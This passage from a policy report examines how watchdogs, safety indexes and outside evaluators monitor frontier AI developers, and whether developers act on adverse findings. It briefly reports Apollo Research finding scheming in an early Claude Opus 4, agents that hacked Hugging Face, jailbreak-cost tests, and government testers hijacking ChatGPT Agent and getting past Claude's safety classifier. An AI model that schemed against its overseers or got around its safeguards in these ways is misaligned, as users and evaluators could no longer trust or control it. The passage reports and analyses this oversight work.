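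An evaluator slanting its findings to please a movement would be more serious. Developers can also use an accusation of such bias to dismiss a worrying report, much as company executives dismiss proxy advice they dislike. The best answer would be for an organisation with different backers to repeat the test. If Accenture, which makes money when its clients adopt Claude, reported the same danger in a Claude model as METR, it would be hard to blame the finding on METR's donors.

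## What can civil-society groups achieve without inside access?

Campaigners, academics and watchdogs who never ask a developer for access can't be threatened with losing it, and they don't need approval from its lawyers to publish. But they miss most of what embedded evaluators see, and have to work from what the company publishes, how its products behave, and what courts, journalists and employees reveal.

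Civil-society groups can learn a good deal without inside access, partly because anyone can attack a released model. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured what it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

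Lawsuits can reveal information that a company would not publish. Outsiders spent two years guessing why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company that he had written a 52-page memo criticising Altman before the dismissal.

### From a company's documents to a grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gather public evidence and send each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered.

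One indicator the Future of Life Institute scores is the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. It compared each policy with 29 items, most of which come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Each item earns 0 to 10 points, with 0 if the staff found no information on it. Anthropic's policy earned 10 for letting employees report anonymously and exchange messages with investigators, but 0 on confirming receipt of a report within seven days.

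The items fall into five categories:

| Category | Items | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 4 | 10 | 5.5 |
| **Average of the categories** | | **5.7** | **5.4** |

If all 29 items counted equally, Anthropic would get 5.9 and OpenAI 5.8. Anthropic's lead therefore comes mostly from the decision to give four items about AI as much weight as eight about reporting channels. One of the four is whether a policy protects employees who report that their company deceived outside evaluators. Anthropic got 10 on that item and OpenAI got 2.

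A panel of seven outside experts sees these scores along with the rest of the evidence. Each panellist grades the areas they know about and decides how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the panellists' grades in each area, then averages the six areas. Anthropic got a B for governance and OpenAI got a C. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), and no company did better. Since the panellists use no fixed weights, a reader can't work out how much the whistleblowing score contributed to Anthropic's governance grade.

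The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, relies less on judgement. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators measure only whether a company discloses something, such as how much water it used to train a model or how it pays the people who produce its training data. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

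SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the documents in which companies say how they will manage severe risks. It asks whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable limits, plans how to reduce the risks and makes someone responsible. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Scores have been low. The highest in the July 2025 edition was Anthropic's, at 35 per cent.

The two indexes often disagree about a company:

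| Developer | Safety index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 35 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 31 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 18 |

DeepSeek fails on safety but scores slightly higher than Meta on transparency, partly because it has published a lot about how it built its model. IBM, which doesn't build frontier models, has the highest transparency score ever, 95.

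### Keeping track of promises

A rating describes a company at one moment, while the Midas Project, a small American watchdog, tracks companies' promises over time. It watches their policy documents for changes and compares what they said they would do with what they did.

Much of this work is comparing successive versions of the same document. Google's first Frontier Safety Framework, for example, said that in some circumstances the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" of a model. The second version said the company's response "may involve" a hold. The Future of Life Institute found no such commitment in the two versions since, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened their own pledges to pause.

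In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its published framework that was still in force. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of any model with "High" cybersecurity ability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but released it without those safeguards. The Midas Project argued that this also broke SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the rule to cover only models that could also work alone for long periods.

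An outsider could find that contradiction between the rule and the rating without inside access, because both were public. This kind of monitoring works best on companies that make precise promises, because a watchdog has little to check when a company promises nothing or promises only to "consider" a pause.

### Do companies change when outsiders complain?

The clearest success came from a leak. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses. Given the timing and the apology, the reporting almost certainly caused the reversal. The Future of Life Institute noted in its summer 2025 index that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after the reporting.

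The transparency index also changed what companies disclosed, at least for a while. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to write reports about themselves. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Companies that appeared in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the rise wasn't just due to different companies taking part. OpenAI, however, gained only one point. Companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. The index clearly caused many of these disclosures, because companies made them in reports they wrote for it.

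In 2025 the average transparency score fell to 41. Headlines overstated the decline in transparency, because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. Only seven companies wrote reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, but the top three scorers all sell to businesses.

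Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, an index can embarrass the worst companies into doing a little more but won't do much to improve the rest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly attributes the differences between companies mainly to their own priorities.

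In other cases a company did what its critics wanted, but it is hard to say why. xAI promised a final safety framework by May 2025 and missed the deadline, which The Midas Project pointed out publicly. xAI published the framework in August. By then it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so the critics may have made no difference. Anthropic had not published its whistleblowing policy when the summer 2025 index came out, but had done so by the summer 2026 edition. In between, campaigners asked companies to publish these policies and California passed SB 53.

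Civil-society groups probably achieved most in the dispute over who would control OpenAI. The company had planned to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. Charities, former employees and campaigners lobbied the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI had reasons to flatter both, and nobody can tell how much each influenced the decision, although the attorneys general had a power to go to court that the campaigners lacked.

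Criticism without such an ally has often failed. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating in October 2024 for replacing some measurable safety limits with vaguer ones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking Anthropic for numerical limits. Four companies weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them on those promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

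### What a good score can hide

Rating a developer's documents can give a very different impression from testing its products. The July index gave Google, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment and xAI a D-. In FAR.AI's test that month, Google's safeguards were about as easy to break as xAI's. The two projects measured different things, though the index does include some safety benchmarks under "current harms". But someone who wanted to know whether a criminal could misuse Gemini would have learned more from FAR.AI's test.

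A company can also raise its score by describing what it already does. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it scored 5.6 on that indicator because it gave details in its answers to the questionnaire. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped those questions and got 0. Z.ai may treat whistleblowers badly, or it may have scored 0 only because it didn't answer. Answering the questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators, so companies also get credit for cooperating with the organisation that grades them.

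The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It grades a company's record on whistleblowing separately from its whistleblowing policy, so that a good policy doesn't hide bad conduct. This works only when the bad conduct has become public.

A score of 0 for silence is still defensible. If silence earned an average mark, a company with something to hide would do best to say nothing. The penalty gives companies a reason to answer. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five also took part in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

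The ratings also share sources. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own panel does the grading. If SaferAI misread a framework, both ratings could be wrong. The two groups also have ties to some of the developers they grade. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who helps fund METR, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first. That ranking probably doesn't depend on his investment, since the Stanford-led transparency index also puts Anthropic ahead of the other frontier developers. But the academics behind that index have ties too. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead it, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then and a colleague reviewed his work.

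Money limits how much of this work anyone can do. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. AI may make such work much cheaper. Wan and colleagues built a research agent on Anthropic's Claude and used it to search for information on six companies that hadn't written reports. On average, for each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could recognise as such. The agent was best at finding facts scattered over many web pages, which is much of the work of tracking companies' promises. Cheaper searching would reduce the monitoring costs in Olson's problem, but the agent can't find what a company hasn't published.

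### Employees as a source

Outsiders depend on employees to disclose unpublished facts. Employees who do so take a large risk for a benefit that goes mostly to strangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Few people would do the same, so whether employees speak depends heavily on the law and company policy.

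California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law. Developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions. But SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned of a danger would have to rely on more general laws.

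Neither law's new protection covers an employee who takes the evidence to a newspaper or The Midas Project. The safety index scored companies on whether they protect employees who go to the media after other channels have failed, or when the public is in imminent danger. Google got 10 points, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic and Meta 0. There are good reasons to send employees to a regulator first, since a leak can expose dangerous technical details and journalists can't inspect a company's computers. But civil-society groups depend on these employees for information, and the law mostly directs them elsewhere.

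A whistleblowing policy also does little if employees don't trust it. Meta's policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but the company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also have discouraged others from talking.

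### OpenAI's subpoenas

Outside groups have no inside access to lose, but a company can still make their work expensive. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena to his home during dinner.

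OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, who was suing to stop its restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk's case in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had joined his side. He called such requests normal in litigation. Encode and The Midas Project said Musk didn't fund them.

Kwon's explanation is a reasonable one for requesting funding records, but OpenAI asked for much more. If a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, that would be relevant to the case, and the public should want to know about it too. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims. The Midas Project hadn't joined Musk's lawsuit, yet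 Tyler Johnston, who runs it, said OpenAI asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

A request like that can intimidate people even if OpenAI didn't mean it to. Former employees will hesitate to talk to a watchdog if the company might obtain their names. Legal fees take a far larger share of a three-person nonprofit's budget than of OpenAI's. Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

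The dispute also complicates the safety index. Sneha Revanur, who founded and leads Encode, is one of the Future of Life Institute's seven panellists, although the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the institute. One harsh grade would have a limited effect on an average, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check.

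### Whom do these groups speak for?

The Future of Life Institute is unelected, and its index reflects its own priorities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who thinks superintelligence is a distant worry, or who wants it soon to cure diseases, may see no reason to mark a company down for not signing.

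The institute can point to some public support. In a poll it commissioned in 2025, 64 per cent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. But agreement on this one demand doesn't make the institute their representative on other issues. The July edition, for example, began grading companies on their military work, about which the public is probably much more divided.

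Other groups have different concerns. The transparency index covers energy use and the treatment of data workers, which the safety index largely leaves out. The coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring included Californian charities that mainly wanted assets meant for the public to stay with the public. Both indexes do less for people worried about their own jobs, as Olson's theory would predict.

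Whether a group represents the public matters more for some claims than for others. A campaigner who tells a legislator that the public wants a ban needs evidence that it does. A rating can be useful even if the organisation that produced it represents nobody, as long as the organisation publishes its evidence. The Future of Life Institute publishes its findings on each indicator, so someone who cares only about privacy can ignore an overall grade such as C+ and read what each company does with users' data.

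## Do developers act on what outside monitors find?

Someone who learns that a company handles their data badly can stop using its products, but usually only the company can fix the problem. The effect of outside monitoring therefore depends on how developers respond. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for evidence of those responses in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026.

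### How the study counted responses

Casper and colleagues gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse. They counted a finding as adverse if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. Companies will find these findings harder to dismiss because the industry set the standard.

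Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86.0 per cent) had no such response.

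Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. Adding a filter counts as a response only if the developer announces that it did so because of the report. A statement that the developer takes biological risks seriously doesn't count.

Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### Fixes that nobody announces

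The study found that companies announced an action and credited it to the finding for 14 per cent of significant findings. Companies can also fix problems without telling anyone, so 14 per cent is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often they act. If they announce and credit only one action in five, for example, they act on 70 per cent of significant findings.

Developers have ordinary reasons for not responding publicly to a finding. Describing a fix can show attackers where to look for similar flaws. A company may have found the problem before the evaluator reported it, or may have replaced the model within a few months with one that doesn't have the flaw. Some fixes also become public late. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes a flaw, found by the security firm Radware, that could have let attackers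 steal a user's information. By Radware's account, OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 and acknowledged it about a month later, so a count of public responses in between would have missed the fix.

Developers' documents are a poor source on how they respond to outside findings. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about what they did. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were the developers' own. The study's sample may also leave out some of the best cases, because government institutes can report flaws to a developer privately and never publish them. Companies had only about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

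None of this helps an outsider decide whether to trust a model. A hospital that reads an alarming evaluation and finds no reply can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or ignored it. The 86 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can verify little, but a poor measure of how often companies ignore evaluators' findings. Retesting the 154 findings on current models would show how many of the problems remain, though not why the others disappeared. No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study.

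### Cases in which a developer acted

The best-documented responses involve the British and American government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate users on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

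The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train the software that detects misuse. OpenAI doesn't say what it did about each report, so readers can't tell whether it acted on all of them. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

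Anthropic made a deeper change after similar tests. When government testers found a way past the software that screens Claude's conversations for dangerous content, the company redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of weakness, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Patching that one attack would have taken less work but left similar ones open.

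These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies benefit from looking responsive. But on the same day, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* pointed readers to both posts and called the collaboration successful. The institute probably wouldn't have done this if it thought the fixes weren't real, though it too had an interest in showing that its work was useful. It also described the work as voluntary, so either company could have declined.

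In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, and said that it had seen similar problems itself, had changed the training, and believed it had largely solved them in the version it released. This is close to what an evaluator would hope for, but nobody can say how much of the change was due to Apollo Research. Readers mostly had to rely on Anthropic's own assessment of the final version.

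It is easier to check how OpenAI responded to METR's advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, because METR published a summary of its recommendations on the company's experiments together with the company's follow-up.

Some criticisms call for better evidence instead of a new safeguard. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. The Belfer Center study wouldn't count a better survey as a response, because a survey changes neither the model nor its safeguards. But Anthropic had used the survey to argue that the risk was low, so correcting the survey could matter as much as fixing a flaw in the software. Nothing obliged Anthropic to follow the recommendations or to explain why if it didn't.

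### Why information alone may do little

Most of these responses fixed flaws that the developer had its own reasons to fix. Suppose that repairing a security flaw costs a company $100,000 and saves it $2 million in lost customers. The company only needs someone to point out the flaw. Suppose instead that an evaluation shows that the company should delay a model for two months, which would cost it $300 million. The delay would avoid $1 billion of expected harm, but only $40 million of that would fall on the company. Even if the evaluator proved all this, the company would lose $260 million by delaying.

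A finding can overcome that problem if it reaches someone with power over the company. ISS's recommendations matter because its clients have votes, and the honest audits in Gujarat went to a regulator that could close a plant. Most findings about AI go to the developer, other researchers and the press. In 2025, OpenAI said the purpose of outside assessments was to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. Those are useful, but they leave the company to decide whether to act.

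Publicity can still change what a company stands to lose. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements within days of a news report, and a bank may hesitate to buy a model that evaluators have criticised. Developers also sometimes act even when it sets them back considerably. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of the summer. But those decisions followed actual incidents, and an evaluator is supposed to get a company to act before one happens.

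Developers would be easier to hold to account if they stated in advance which results would lead to which actions. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so if a framework contained a precise rule, an evaluator's finding could be evidence that the developer had broken the law. But the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lack measurable thresholds or don't make clear who has the authority to decide. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's biological tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain what results would have changed its mind.

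*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations do harm because they make outsiders prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. The essay is right that a developer under no obligation to prove anything can treat a lack of alarming findings as permission to continue. But it also suggests that evaluations might have to stop altogether, which doesn't follow. Users of ChatGPT Agent were safer after CAISI's tests, and if a company had to prove its model safe, someone would still need to check the proof.

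Shifting the burden of proof also requires some agreement on what counts as proof. Cotra points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. The problem is less serious for security flaws, where an attack either works or doesn't. It is worst for the risk that a model will escape human control. A government that wanted to compel action on a finding of that kind would first have to decide how much evidence is enough.

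### What happens to a finding in other industries

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms like those in these industries, covering access, response, remedy, verification and follow-up. Some examples from American law show how such mechanisms connect a finding to a power to act:

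| Industry | What can follow from a finding |
|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall of dangerous food if the company won't recall it voluntarily. |
| Drugs | The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until the company has answered its objections. |
| Nuclear energy | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make a plant's operator explain in writing how it will correct a violation and by when. It can also order the plant to shut down. |
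| Transport | The Department of Transportation must answer safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days. |
| Banking | Supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and fine it if it disobeys. |

The NTSB is the closest of these to an AI evaluator, because it investigates accidents but can't order anyone to do anything. When it sends the department a recommendation, the department has to say whether it will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal. The board tracks each recommendation until it is satisfied with the response or gives up. By its own count, recipients have acted on roughly four in five.

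That figure isn't comparable with the 14 per cent for AI, because the board tracks its recommendations for years and hears back from the recipients, while the Belfer Center researchers had to search for public announcements. But the NTSB's record suggests that a monitor can have influence without the power to compel action. It helps that many of its recommendations go to regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which can make them binding on airlines. AI evaluators have no right to a response and usually have no regulator to send their findings to.

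The comparison may also make the other industries look better than they are. Regulators don't always use their powers. The regulator in Gujarat, for example, rarely punished plants that were only slightly over the limit. Those who oversee drugs and aircraft have also had decades to develop tests that predict harm. Giving a regulator the power to hold back a model would do more good once evaluators could tell with some confidence which models should be held back.

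### Duties to respond, remedy and verify

A duty to respond would require a developer to answer each significant finding within a fixed time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a voluntary version, in which the company publishes which recommendations it intends to adopt, who is responsible for each and when it expects to finish them. It also describes an arrangement in which the public learns only the purpose and dates of an assessment. That would protect secrets but would not show outsiders whether the company had acted.

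Answering takes little effort, so a duty to respond is probably the easiest of the three to introduce. If one had been in force, the researchers would have had a reply to each of the 154 findings, even if many were refusals. But companies might learn to write good replies without acting on the findings, much as British investors learned to write good stewardship reports.

Developers could have a duty to fix the problems that monitors find, and someone else could have a duty to verify the fixes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how this could work with *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers. The developer would document what it had done and why, then send this to the verifier and to the public body that oversees verifiers. The verifier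 would retest the model in the settings where people use it and check that the fix hadn't caused related problems elsewhere. It would also publish the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations.

When an evaluator finds a way past a model's safeguards, the developer may have to keep the details of its fix secret. Outsiders could still rely on the fix if they knew that the evaluator had tried again and failed. But retesting costs money, and the evaluators good enough to do it are already short of staff.

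A workable rule would require developers to respond to every significant finding but require a remedy only for those that cross a threshold set in advance. Someone other than the developer or the evaluator would settle disputes. Requiring a remedy for every adverse finding would go too far, because evaluators make mistakes, and a company forced to act on each alarm might add safeguards that block useful work without making anyone safer.

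Even a strict rule would apply only to what the evaluators had a chance to find. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report covered that week. If the main cause lay earlier, in how OpenAI had trained the agents, a duty to fix the problems the report identified might not have removed that cause.

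## Can standards or laws keep monitors independent?

OpenAI could limit the Hugging Face investigators to one week of events because only a contract governed their work. An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the job to one that doesn't. If every evaluator insisted on the same minimum terms, or a law imposed them, developers couldn't avoid those terms by choosing a less demanding evaluator.

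### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its main condition for independence is that the company providing the AI system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's stake in their organisation. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters.

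Bak-Coleman tests the checklist on an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and left to start an evaluation organisation. He funds it with money from the charity of the company's first investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman finds no specific question on the checklist that would reveal any of this.

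AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator would read as covering those the specific questions miss. METR disclosed its employee's job talks with Anthropic even though no question asked about them. But a general requirement depends on the evaluator's judgement, and specific questions are most useful when that judgement is poor. Medical journals ask about conflicts from recent years as well as current ones, and the forum could easily copy their questions.

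It would be harder to find someone to check the answers on the checklist, which evaluators complete themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum that wrote the standard, and it is also one of the main organisations bound by it. Such arrangements are common in young professions, but British investors' experience with stewardship codes suggests that self-reporting improves the reports more than the work they describe.

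In September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, the forum published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator or does other significant business with it. No payment depends on the findings, and the evaluator has full editorial control.
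2. **Variety.** Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Evaluators can also talk directly to the board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The developer doesn't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
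5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and can talk to staff one to one.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed the conditions, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The conditions are specific enough to judge existing arrangements. OpenAI's pilots satisfy much of the second condition but clearly fail the fifth. If Accenture's evaluators work inside Anthropic, its business of training staff and clients to use Claude seems to conflict with the first. Nobody has yet set up the secure funding that the fourth requires.

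Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity, yet two months later Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI that doesn't meet the fifth condition. A published minimum doesn't bind even its supporters, and the letter calls for conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, says that its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's results, make them more robust by using independent methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. These are good reasons for a company to hire an evaluator, but an evaluator could serve all three purposes without publishing anything the company disliked, and the company still decides when an assessment is appropriate.

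### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The code makes exceptions for a model that resembles one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The developer chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one for its next model. No public body licenses evaluators under the code.

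Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that only Illinois requires independent audits. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required yearly audits, and legislators removed an audit requirement from a later bill, SB 53, before he signed it.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, starting in 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

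The law is weaker on enforcement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Anthropic's public share offering raised about 27,000 times the larger sum. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law also gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although developers must keep a copy. An auditor could record a serious failure in a passage that the developer then redacts, and the attorney general might never learn of it.

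California took a voluntary route with SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It creates a system for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs). An earlier version, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill passed without that protection, though some accounts list it as having failed.

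The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do can choose which one and pay it "at reasonable market rates", provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from the system, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives developers a reason to buy an audit, but those that want to show it to a jury will want a favorable result.

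A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, auditors must be registered to carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a patchwork of rules. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether California should make developers embed evaluators, according to Johnson.

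In a Connecticut pilot, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits. A certificate would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

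### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of duty. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough in the first place, including for models that the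 company uses only internally. Its work would follow a timetable:

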